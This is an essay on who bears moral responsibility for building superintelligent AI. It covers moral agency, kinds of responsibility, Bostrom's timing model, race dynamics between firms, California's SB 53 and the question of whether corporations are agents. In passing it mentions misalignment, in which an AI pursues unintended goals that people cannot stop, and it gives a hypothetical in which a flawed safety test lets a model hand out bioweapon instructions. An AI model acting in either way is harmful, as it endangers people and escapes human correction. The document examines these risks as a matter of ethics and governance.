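# Who Is Responsible for the Decision to Build Superintelligent AI: Individuals, Companies, States or Humanity

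## What does it mean to be responsible for building advanced AI?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it yet, but several frontier companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are working towards it. Frontier companies train the most capable AI systems of their time. Superintelligence could affect everyone alive, so it matters who has to answer for the choice to build it. The candidates include the people who do the work, the companies that employ them, the investors who fund it, the states that allow it and humanity as a whole.

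People disagree sharply about what would follow. About 170,000 people now die each day, and in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) describes the hope that AI will speed up medicine until doctors can cure every disease and reverse ageing. He also describes the fears of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard the arrival of superintelligence as almost certain doom in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and want a global ban. They worry about misalignment, in which the system pursues goals its makers never intended and people cannot stop it.

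Bostrom's simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful launch of superintelligent AI they would permanently face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it still raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. With 60 years instead, it falls to one in three. The model also counts only people who already exist, so it leaves out the loss of all future generations.

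Bostrom compares the decision to build superintelligent AI with that of a heart patient weighing a dangerous operation against a disease that will otherwise kill him. The question of responsibility arises because a few people at a few companies are taking steps that put everyone else's lives at risk, whereas the patient decides only about his own.

### Moral agents and the conditions for responsibility

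Only moral agents can be morally responsible. A moral agent is a being or body that can understand moral reasons, act on them and be answerable for what it does. A storm can destroy a house, but it isn't morally responsible for the damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives normal adults as the standard case and notes that most people think very young children and non-human animals lack the necessary capacities. Whether companies and states have these capacities is disputed.

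AI systems themselves are a simpler case for now. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, hold that today's systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose not to act as they do. That reason is open to challenge, since many of the philosophers who think the laws of nature fix human choices still hold people responsible because they act as they choose. Porter and colleagues also list other reasons philosophers have offered, such as a lack of consciousness or understanding. If today's systems are not moral agents, a company cannot hand its duties over to its own product, and anyone who says "the model did it" still has to explain what the people around the model did.

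A person must be a moral agent to be responsible for an event, but that alone is not enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of responsibility also require a causal connection between the person and the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act without outside compulsion.

The knowledge requirement for responsibility is the hardest to apply to AI, since nobody knows what a superintelligent system would do. Philosophers disagree about how much a person must foresee to be blamed for a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) discusses a case in which John presses a button that starts a treadmill, so that Mary falls and breaks her arm. Some philosophers say John is to blame for the broken arm only if he believed this kind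 of injury might follow. Others say it is enough that he believed somebody might get hurt. Few developers could describe in advance exactly how a future system might do harm, so the stricter view would excuse almost all of them. On the looser view, a developer who believes the technology might kill people already knows enough to be blamed if it does.

Ignorance does not always excuse a person, either. If John never learned what the button does because he threw away the instructions unread, most philosophers think he may still be to blame. Holly Smith calls the earlier failure a "benighting act", an act or omission that leaves a person unaware that what he does later is wrong. A company that declines to run a safety test because it might not like the result would be committing a benighting act.

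Carrying blame backwards like this faces a serious objection. If blame requires awareness, then John is to blame for discarding the booklet only if he realised at the time that discarding it was wrong. If he did not, we have to look for a still earlier act that he knew was wrong, and we may never find one. Philosophers such as Michael Zimmerman conclude that people are blameworthy far less often than common sense supposes. Their opponents reply that awareness need not be conscious at the moment of acting, because otherwise a person could escape blame by not thinking about what he was doing. That reply seems right for a frontier company, where people regularly discuss the dangers, but it helps less with a junior employee whom nobody told about them.

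Control raises a similar difficulty. Van de Poel and Sand observe that some risks of a new technology may be impossible to know before they occur, and nobody can deliberately avoid such risks. They suggest asking what type of control each type of responsibility requires. Perhaps nobody can guarantee that a new system will work safely, but a company controls whether to test it and whether to continue after a worrying result.

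### A faulty safety test

"Responsible" has several meanings, and people often shift between them when arguing about AI. An example helps separate them. Suppose an engineer at a frontier company writes a test to check whether a new model will help a user make a biological weapon. A bug makes the test record some dangerous answers as refusals. The model passes, the company releases it, and months later somebody follows its instructions and hurts people.

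The engineer is causally responsible if her work was one of the causes. Porter and colleagues use a standard that lawyers call NESS, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the result. Here the set includes the false pass, the company's rule that a pass clears a model for release, and the attacker's intentions. Without the false pass, the company would have held the model back, and the other conditions would not have been enough to produce the result. The attacker and whoever wrote the release rule are also causes, and NESS does not rank the causes.

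None of this settles whether the engineer did anything wrong. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion has caused it, even if she had no reason to expect one. Porter and colleagues report that people so easily confuse causing harm with doing wrong that NHS England advises its incident investigators not to use the word "cause" at all.

Forward-looking responsibility is an obligation to see to it that something happens or does not happen. The engineer took on such an obligation when she accepted the job of writing the test, before anyone was hurt. Porter and colleagues treat these duties as part of a person's role and say that, to be assigned fairly, a duty should be clear, achievable and compatible with the person's other duties. A manager who allows a week for a test that needs a month, or who insists on a launch date that leaves no time to check it, has assigned the work badly.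 The obligation continues after the launch, so if the engineer discovers the bug then, she has to report it, even if the original mistake was innocent.

Backward-looking responsibility means being open to blame or praise for something already done. If no competent reviewer could have found the bug, the engineer caused harm but is not to blame. Now suppose she skipped a check to finish early, knowing that it would catch such bugs. Blame is appropriate because she acted freely, could have foreseen the danger and fell short of the care she owed to others. If her manager told her to skip the check, he is open to blame too. How much blame remains with her is a further question, and is one case of what philosophers call the problem of many hands.

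The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* reports Zimmerman's view that the consequences of a wrong decision add nothing to the blame the decision itself deserves, even when the person foresaw them. Applied to companies, this view would make two firms that took the same reckless gamble equally blameworthy, even if, by luck, only one of them caused a disaster.

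Legal liability, by contrast, means that a court can punish someone or order compensation. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, a victim who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covered. The victim may well sue the company instead of the engineer, because an employer is often liable for wrongs that its employees commit at work. *What's my role?* (2024), a study of responsibility for safety-critical AI, points out that this vicarious liability can fall on someone who made no causal contribution.

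Legal liability can therefore extend beyond moral blame, but it can also fail to cover everyone who may be at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Porter and colleagues note that only the safety driver, who had been negligent, bore criminal liability, although investigators had documented engineering failures at the company. Prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit.

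Civil liability of this kind also applies only after harm has occurred. That is tolerable for car accidents, but a catastrophe on the scale that Yudkowsky and Soares predict would leave no court to hear the case and no one to assign blame. Any discussion of superintelligence therefore has to focus mainly on forward-looking responsibility.

### The chain of decisions

An obligation to steer the future makes sense only for someone who has some power over it. Persson and Hedlund (2021), in *The future of AI in our hands?*, hold as a principle that if we accept that a person has a certain responsibility, we must also accept that she should have a matching degree of influence. Working out each party's obligations therefore requires knowing what that party controls.

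Bostrom models the decision to build superintelligence as a single event for simplicity, but he concedes in a footnote that there may be no specific moment of launch, only a continuous process of advances, deployments and integration into the economy. The work before any launch also involves separate decisions made by different people.

Building advanced AI takes a lot of money. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans would take "millions of chips, tens of billions of dollars (at least)", according to a website where Lockwood collects predictions about advanced AI. A company's executives decide to seek such sums and its board normally approves the plan, but investors and lenders decide whether to provide the money. Investors and lenders have less control over a company like Google, which can pay for much of its AI work with money from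 its other businesses.

Executives decide how many researchers and engineers they want to hire and what those people will work on, but each candidate decides whether to accept and each employee decides whether to stay. An employee therefore has full control over whether she contributes, though usually very little over the project.

The millions of chips also come from outside. Chip makers and data centre owners choose their customers. Governments can intervene too, for instance by blocking exports of advanced chips or refusing permission for a new data centre.

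The next step is the training run, a long computation in which a company feeds data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. In an ordinary company, executives decide how large the run will be and when it begins. Engineers start it, monitor it and can notice if something looks wrong. The executives' decision is probably the hardest for an outsider to influence, since a company can make it in private with money and chips it already has.

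Some lawmakers have begun to single out the largest training runs. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually known as SB 53, contains two thresholds. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* gives them as more than 10^26 computing operations in training and more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue. Politicians could have chosen other numbers. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, the bill's revenue threshold was originally 100 million dollars, but lawmakers raised it and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to meet opponents' concerns.

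The company also decides whether to release a model, but the public can see more at this stage. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), SB 53 requires every developer of a frontier model, including those below the revenue threshold, to publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Only developers above the threshold must also include their assessments of catastrophic risks and say whether outside evaluators took part. The European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties, but developers make those disclosures directly to regulators.

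A model can do damage before it is released, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the developer's activity must "materially contribute" to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. Philosophers treat knowledge and causal connection as conditions for blame, and SB 53 uses them to define a duty to anticipate harm.

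Finally, legislators and governments decide what the law permits. In the United States, state and federal governments have disagreed about how to regulate AI. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as the country's first enforceable framework for the most advanced AI systems, passed while the federal debate had stalled. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists a later executive order, from December 2025, against the "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" that it attributes to varying state laws. But even California's law mostly requires companies to disclose what they are doing rather than restricting it.

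Porter and colleagues say an institution can be responsible for its omissions. A legislature that could forbid a dangerous training run but does not do so has chosen to leave the decision to the company's executives.

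## Why does each decision-maker face a different moral question?

In the essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher recalls that many students, once they understand the argument that superintelligence could kill everyone, ask "Why are we still building this?" Many other people seem to feel the same. In a February 2026 Pew survey cited in the essay, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% said too slowly. But hardly any of that 63% work on AI, and an executive can cancel only her own company's training runs. The students' "we" includes people with very different powers and duties, so a good answer for one may be useless to another.

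The moral question differs from one decision-maker to the next, depending on the options each has, what happens if it abstains, whom its role obliges it to serve, and what it knows.

### Options and the result of abstaining

If humanity could act as a single agent, it could build superintelligence now, build it later or never build it. A company can't choose between these futures, because it can stop or slow only its own work. A government can forbid dangerous training runs within its borders and bargain with other governments. A researcher can take a job, refuse it, resign or speak out. Most philosophers think nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so even if the world should wait 20 years to build superintelligence, that doesn't settle whether a researcher should accept a job offer.

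Nobody would build superintelligence if all of humanity abstained, but if only one company abstains, its rivals will probably carry on. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, Anthropic has written that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that the world lacks. States have a similar worry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a fear among American companies and policymakers that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China.

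*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows how different this can make a company's question from humanity's. It models firms racing to be first with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. The more firms there are, the larger the share each one puts into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they still race although achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for them.

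Dziuda explains why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches. A catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win. This mathematical result doesn't prove that real companies reason this way, but it explains how an executive could sincerely warn that AI is dangerous, ask for regulation and keep building.

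### Roles and knowledge

Decision-makers' roles give them special duties to particular groups. A government owes its citizens protection it doesn't owe foreigners, even though a catastrophe would kill both. Company directors have duties to shareholders, and a pension fund manager invests other people's savings. Those savings are now at risk in any AI slowdown, since Axios puts the share of American wealth in AI-linked stocks at a record one-third.

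The duties that come with a role add to the duties everybody has, but don't cancel them. A lorry driver's contract obliges him to deliver on time, but it doesn't permit him to drive through a crowd. *A frontier AI company should shut down* calls the fear that investors might sue one of the worst excuses for risking everyone's lives, and that seems right.

Some decision-makers also know more than others. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says he believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". Voters can't look at the test results behind that judgement, as Pachocki can, so they have to decide how far to trust someone whose employer is in the race.

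Governments have to act before anyone knows the most important facts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who promises that the monthly risk of catastrophe will never exceed a fixed ceiling. The regulator also promises that development will never fall more than 12 months behind its full-speed schedule, because a longer delay would let a rival catch up.

In Gan's main scenario, the final system would be about 57 times more dangerous than the ceiling allows if nobody did any more safety research. Bringing it under the ceiling means halving the risk 5.8 times, which would take about 17 months at 2.9 months per halving, even if the company devoted all its computing power to safety. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the regulator can extend it to at most 30. If safety research turns out to be less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no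 rule can meet both the risk ceiling and the time limit. The regulator must commit to a rule before knowing how productive the research will be. Gan's figures come from forecasters' judgements, since nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes.

Putting these differences together gives each decision-maker its own question.

| Decision-maker | Question |
|---|---|
| Humanity | Should humanity ever build superintelligence and, if so, when and with what safeguards? |
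| A state | What should the government allow, forbid or fund at home, given how other states may respond? |
| A company | Should the company keep building more capable AI when its rivals may continue without it? |
| An executive | How should she use the powers of her post, and at what point should she refuse or resign? |
| A researcher | Should she do this particular work at this particular company? |
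| An investor | Should he put money into the company, and what should he demand in return? |
| A voter | Which candidates and policies should she support, when her single vote will rarely decide anything? |

### Bostrom's heart patient

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* addresses the part of humanity's question that concerns people already alive. His 97% threshold rests on two rough estimates of life expectancy. World life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median person is a little over 30, which Bostrom rounds to 40 remaining years. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07% a year. Anyone who faced that rate permanently would live 1 ÷ 0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400.

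On these figures, a launch raises average life expectancy as long as *x*, the probability that it kills everyone, is below about 97%. Bostrom also gives better years of life more weight. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only to 60 but made life twice as good, the threshold would be two in three, compared with one in three if only length counted.

The surgery analogy is his answer to people who compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, but a heart patient who declines an operation still has heart disease. The patient can also wait for a better surgeon. This makes sense while the operation is getting safer quickly, but the patient may die in the meantime.

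Bostrom turns this into a model of timing, in which safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk every year. His equations reduce to a rule that says to launch once the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *ρ* + *r*)

where *m*₀ is today's yearly death rate (1/40), *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), *ρ* is the rate at which people discount future years, and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. With a discount rate of 3% and research that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the rule says to launch when the risk reaches about 15%. In Bostrom's tables for this case, people who start with a 50% risk should wait 11.3 years and people who start with a 20% risk should wait 2.6 years. If the risk is only 5%, they should launch at once.

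This rule uses an average death rate, but individual death rates vary. The old and the sick may not survive a long wait, so Bostrom concludes that they should generally prefer an earlier date than the young and healthy. If the risk starts at 50%, putting other life expectancies into the same rule gives a best wait of about 1.6 years for someone with 10 years left to live and about 15 years for someone with 60 years left.

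Bostrom thinks the poor should also usually prefer an earlier launch, because someone whose life is hard loses less if it fails and gains more if it succeeds. Poor countries have younger populations, which favors a later date, but he finds that their shorter life expectancy outweighs this. A government that gives extra weight to its worst-off citizens would therefore have a reason to hurry. But the poor benefit only if the cures reach them, and Bostrom sets aside the question of who would gain most from a successful launch, though he mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others.

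### Objections and replies

Unlike the heart operation, launching superintelligence would risk a healthy 20-year-old's life partly so that doctors could cure an 80-year-old, and nobody would have asked either of them. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

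In reply to a similar objection, Bostrom has said that a patient makes the final decision about surgery, but somebody else can still work out the odds to help him choose. He says the same applies to AI, whoever ought to make the decision. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it also means the calculation can't give a company or a government the authority to launch.

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that *x* can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, which is more than 40, so this deal passes the same test as a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the deal monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the all-or-nothing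 gamble is worse, because the surviving 3% could have children.

Bostrom answers that the threshold shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. It doesn't account for how the gains are distributed or whether a person's thousandth year is worth as much as his fiftieth. His later models include some of these factors, but the difficulty remains, because any model that only adds up each person's expected welfare will score the two deals equally if a lottery picks the survivors. The added factors also don't always change the advice much. Suppose the risk starts at 50%, research removes 10% of it a year, and life after a launch is twice as good. Giving less weight to additional years then lengthens the best delay from 6.7 years to 8.4.

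His other reply is that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are identical. A state that declines to ban AI could perhaps use this distinction and say that it is allowing something to happen, but a company that trains and launches the system can't describe its own conduct that way.

The most serious omission is future people. Bostrom leaves them out deliberately, and he notes that his earlier work found that even very long delays can be best when future generations count, provided that waiting lowers the risk of extinction. He has told readers that he sees the paper's viewpoint as only one part of a more complicated view.

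Haggstrom calls this limitation a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions that policymakers may draw from his work. He also doubts that the model captures what living people want. He suspects that the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. That is a guess, but many people do want their grandchildren to have a world to live in, and a model that counts only a person's own years leaves out that wish.

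When critics said that no society decides this way, Bostrom replied that voters and governments put little weight on people who might live thousands of years from now, and not much on foreigners alive today. He may well be right about how governments behave, but it doesn't follow that they should behave that way when the risk is extinction. His calculation is a useful reminder that delay has victims too, but it can't settle the moral question humanity faces on its own.

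### Nobody holds the knob

Bostrom admits that he has written as if someone could choose the date and had the job of choosing the right one. In reality, he says, "nobody has full control" and different actors want different things, so he declines to draw policy recommendations from his models alone.

Bostrom compares three kinds of pause to show how much depends on who is acting. A company that is ahead can use its lead for extra safety work. This needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, but he thinks current leads are only a few months. A government can impose a longer moratorium, at the risk of pushing the work into the military or keeping the ban for too long. An international prohibition could last longer still. Weak enforcement may let development continue in the least cooperative countries, while strict enforcement could require a system that itself becomes oppressive.

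So the head of a company can't treat the 97% threshold as permission to launch, because Bostrom's simple model compares launching now with never launching. If a rival would launch a year later anyway, the company's launch brings the cures forward by only a year, rather than turning 40 years of life into 1,400. It also replaces the rival's risk of catastrophe with the company's own. The benefit is much smaller than in the model, and whether launching is worthwhile depends mostly on how the two risks compare.

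### One set of risks and three answers

An invented example shows how the same facts can lead to different answers. Suppose two companies are racing to build superintelligence, one careful and one careless. If the careless company leads, there is a 25% risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. If the careful company leads, the risk is 15%. If everyone waits for better safety research, it is 5%. The careful company has a 40% chance of leading, so while both are racing the total risk is

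0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 25% = 21%.

Humanity should compare a 21% risk with a 5% risk. With 8 billion people alive, the 16-point difference amounts to 1.28 billion expected deaths (the number of possible deaths multiplied by their probability). But about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, and some of them would die because of the wait. Even if superintelligence could have prevented all of those deaths, a wait of up to about 20 years would save more lives than were lost during it. On these figures humanity should wait, unless the safety research would take several decades.

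The careful company can't choose the 5% risk. If it leaves, the careless company leads and the risk is 25%, minus whatever the slower race saves. Leaving is better only if it saves more than 4 percentage points. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms with fewer rivals put less into speed, so leaving might give the careless company more time for safety. It might also change government policy. *A frontier AI company should shut down* argues that policymakers would notice if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because it thought its product might end the human race. Cutting the risk from 25% to 5% would save 20 points, so leaving is safer if it has more than a one in five chance of doing this.

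The 4-point figure depends on how likely the company thinks it is to lead and how careful it thinks it is. If it had only a 10% chance of leading, the risk with it in the race would be 24%, and leaving would need to save just over 1 point. If it were no more careful than its rival, its presence would bring no benefit, and any saving would favour leaving. Lawfare observes that each frontier company might believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going, but they can't all be right.

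Suppose a researcher is considering a safety job at the careful company, and that her work would lower its risk from 15% to 14.9%. This reduction matters only if the careful company leads, so the total risk falls by 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.04 percentage points. Among 8 billion people, that is 3.2 million fewer expected deaths. This figure is an average, since her work has a 1 in 2,500 chance of preventing everyone's death and otherwise makes no difference to whether they live or die. Few careers offer anything comparable. The benefit would disappear if her work also sped up the race enough to add 0.04 points to the risk, which she may find hard to judge from inside the company.

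On these numbers, humanity should wait, the company should stay unless leaving lowers the risk by more than 4 percentage points, and the researcher should take the job. These answers are consistent because humanity is comparing 21% with 5%, the company is comparing 21% with a little below 25%, and the researcher is comparing 21% with 20.96%. The researcher could consistently take the job and vote for a politician who promised to make every company wait.

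Joe Carlsmith seems to be in roughly this position. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he announced that he was leaving a philanthropic funder to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. He supports strong, coordinated limits on AI development and doesn't think its present benefits would justify the risk if there were no race. Jacob Coxon chose differently, announcing his resignation in September 2026 after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), he said that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. The two men may disagree about how much good a worried researcher can do inside an AI company, even if they agree about what the world should do.

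They may also disagree about whether expected deaths are all that matters. If the careful company stays, it has a 40% chance of being the one to expose everybody to a 15% risk of death. Someone who thinks it is worse to endanger people yourself than to let a rival endanger them might leave even if leaving saved less than 4 points. Each party can calculate how its choice would change the total risk, but not whether a smaller total justifies taking part.

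A company that stays in the race because its rivals won't stop may still not have done enough. If every party takes the others' behaviour as fixed, the risk remains at 21%, although everyone would prefer 5%. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that can credibly commit to moving more slowly leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. The company therefore has a strong reason to look for commitments that would change what its rivals do.

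## Can a company or a state be a moral agent?

Anyone who talks about a company's reasons assumes that a company can have them. Its directors and engineers can, but philosophers have argued for decades about whether the company can too, as something distinct from the people in it. If it can, the company itself may owe duties and deserve blame. Otherwise, "the company must not launch this system" is only a loose way of telling certain people what they must do.

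The dispute is about group agents, which are organised groups that use a decision procedure to form their own judgements and act on them. Companies, courts, universities and states are the usual examples. A crowd of pedestrians isn't a group agent because it has no procedure for making decisions, and humanity as a whole may lack one too.

### How a group could decide

Peter French, an American philosopher, gave the case for group agents its modern form in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He argued that a company acts through its "corporate internal decision structure". *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) describes this structure as an organisational chart, which sets out people's roles and responsibilities, together with policies for how they should make decisions.

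French used these policies to separate what a company does from what its employees do. Suppose a frontier company's rules say that a model may be released only after a safety committee has reviewed it and the chief executive has approved its release. If the model is then released, the company has released it. If an engineer copies the model to a public website without that approval, the company hasn't released it, even though the public has it.

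Critics objected that companies often don't follow their own organization charts. An executive may settle a matter in a phone call and leave the committee to approve it afterwards. This is a good reason to look at how a company really works, but it doesn't show that companies have no decision procedure, because informal habits can be one too.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit start from a general definition of an agent. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), he admits that even a thermostat can count as an agent, since it registers one temperature, aims at another and turns on the heating.

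List also argues that group agents are real and not just a figure of speech. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents that pursue profit, and scholars of international relations explain the Cold War by treating the United States and the Soviet Union as players with aims and beliefs. List says that if the social sciences can't explain a group's behaviour without describing it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one. Much depends on whether "can't" means in practice or in principle, because an account of what every official in Washington and Moscow thought and did might explain the Cold War just as well, even if nobody could write it.

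Pettit (2007), in *Responsibility Incorporated*, sets three conditions for a group to be a moral agent. The group must face significant choices, be able to recognise the relative value of its options, and be able to choose based on those values. List and Pettit use a version of these conditions in their joint work.

A frontier company deciding whether to release a dangerous model faces a significant choice. It can also judge the options if it has people whose job is to assess them and a procedure for turning their assessments into a company position. List gives compliance departments and ethics committees as examples. Pettit calls such a group "conversable", meaning that outsiders can challenge its conduct with reasons and get reasons back. He argues in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* that conversable agents are fit to be held responsible, and that corporations, being conversable,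 are too.

A company is a moral agent only if its judgements about right and wrong affect what it does. Being able to explain its decisions isn't enough, because a press office can supply reasons for anything. If a safety committee's objections could never delay a release, for example, the committee would not be evidence that the company is a moral agent.

Of these conditions, AI companies are most likely to dispute control, since a company in a race may say that its rivals leave it no choice. List thinks a company that makes a risky decision may well have been free to make a safer one, which its board may even have considered and dismissed. A board that votes on whether to launch can choose not to, even if that is expensive.

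### A board of three

The best-known argument for treating a group's judgement as its own uses a puzzle called the discursive dilemma. A frontier company with three directors might have a policy of launching a new system if and only if the safety evidence is adequate and a rival would otherwise take the lead. Director A accepts both claims. B thinks the evidence is adequate but doesn't believe a rival would lead. C believes a rival would lead but thinks the evidence is inadequate.

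| | Is the safety evidence adequate? | Would a rival otherwise lead? | Should the company launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on each claim separately, each passes by two votes to one, and the policy then requires the company to launch. If they vote on the launch itself, it fails by two votes to one. B and C both want to wait, but for different reasons, and neither reason has majority support.

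If the board accepted every majority view, it would hold that the evidence is adequate, that a rival would otherwise lead, that these two facts are enough to justify a launch, and that the company shouldn't launch. A regulator who asked why the company was waiting would get no coherent answer. To be consistent, the board has to overrule a majority of its directors on at least one of these points.

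Now suppose that C changes her mind about the rival and rejects both claims. A still favours launching, and B and C still oppose it. But the claim about the rival now fails by two votes to one, so a board that votes claim by claim delays the launch, whereas in the first case it went ahead. Knowing only what each director thinks about launching therefore isn't enough to work out what the company will do.

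For this reason, List and Pettit deny that a group's judgement on a question is simply its members' judgement on that question. But they don't think the group has a mind independent of its members. The directors' views on all the questions, together with the voting rule, still settle what the company decides.

A group can even reach a conclusion that all its members reject. List describes a court of three judges who can hold a defendant liable for breach of contract only if he did a certain act, the contract prohibited it and the contract was valid. Each judge rejects a different one of these points, so all three think he isn't liable. But two judges accept each point, so the court will find him liable if it votes point by point. The board could end up in the same position if its policy also required that nobody could steal the system, and each director doubted that a different requirement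 had been met.

A larger board can have the same problem. On a board of nine, a claim can pass with four directors voting against it, so three claims can pass with up to 12 "no" votes in total. That is enough for every director to reject at least one claim and therefore oppose the launch, even though the board approves it.

### Individualist objections

People who think only individuals can be moral agents have several replies. The simplest is that talk about a group's beliefs is shorthand for talk about its members' beliefs. Anthony Quinton, whom List quotes, said that ascribing a state of mind to a group "is always an indirect way of ascribing such predicates to its members". In his view, to say that the working class is determined to resist a law is to say that all or most workers are.

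The board of three is a counterexample to Quinton's general claim. "The company judges that it should launch" can't mean that most of its directors judge that it should, because most of them don't. Quinton may still be right about the working class, which has no decision procedure.

Kirk Ludwig defends a more careful individualism, in which a statement about what a group did is a statement about what many people did in their roles. On this view, "the board decided to launch" means that three people voted under a rule they all recognised, and the rule turned their votes into a result. Most of them may dislike the result, but the same can happen when friends choose a restaurant, and nobody concludes from this that the friends have a collective mind.

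I think the discursive dilemma alone proves that a group's procedure can produce a result its members reject, but not that the group is an agent. List and Pettit's argument also depends on the claim that companies keep their judgements consistent over time, respond to reasons and act on the outcome.

Manuel Velasquez, one of French's main critics, objects that an agent is morally responsible only for what it brings about through its own intention and its own body. A company has no body, and its employees write the code and sign the orders, so he thinks they are the ones responsible. Defenders of group agency can answer that a general is responsible for a massacre his soldiers carry out. But the general gave the order himself, whereas a company can give orders only through people. Whether this difference matters depends on whether an act can be the company's own because its procedures produced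 it, which is what the two sides disagreed about in the first place.

Other critics say that a company can't be guilty because it can't feel guilt. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess reply that a company can have something that works like guilt. It can recognise that it did wrong, apologise, compensate the victims and change its rules. Even if it does all this from fear of lawsuits, some people apologise for the same reason, and we still hold them responsible for what they did. The feeling matters more if blame is meant to make the wrongdoer suffer, because a fine can't make a company feel remorse.

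The way people talk about responsibility doesn't settle the dispute. People who blame a company may think it is a moral person, but *The Duo-Dimensionality of Corporate Responsibility* suggests they may instead want it to accept legal responsibility and pay, or may really be blaming the people who made the decision. Similarly, Persson and Hedlund ask how to divide responsibility for AI between individuals and "other actors", and an individualist can accept this question by reading "other actors" as shorthand for people in certain positions.

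Treating a company's duties as shorthand for its members' duties works less well over long periods. Suppose a company promises never to train a system above a certain level without outside approval, and ten years later every director has left. Most people would say the promise still binds the company. An individualist has to say that the new directors inherited a duty when they took their seats. That position is possible, but it gives the company's past decisions almost the same role that List and Pettit give them.

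### Autonomy and artificial members

Another objection is that although companies can deliberate, their choices are not really their own. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä say the standard view is that groups, like robots and animals, are not morally responsible. But List says philosophers widely accept that at least some companies are responsible, so neither side can settle the question by appealing to what most philosophers think.

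Hakli and Mäkelä's later paper, *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), draws on Alfred Mele's theory that autonomy depends on an agent's history. If someone secretly rewired a generous man so that he cared only about money, he might still reason well the next morning, but his greed wouldn't be his own in the way that responsibility requires. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that a robot would lack autonomy because of its history, even if it had every other capacity of a moral agent. The same worry applies to a company, because its founders chose its purpose before it could judge anything.

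Courtenage thinks this argument works against machines, at least when their designers fix their aims in detail, but not against companies. A company's decisions depend on human members who can choose freely and apply their own judgement to the aims they were given. This reply seems strong for a company whose directors can rewrite its charter or refuse to follow it, but weaker for one whose staff may only ask which option earns the most money.

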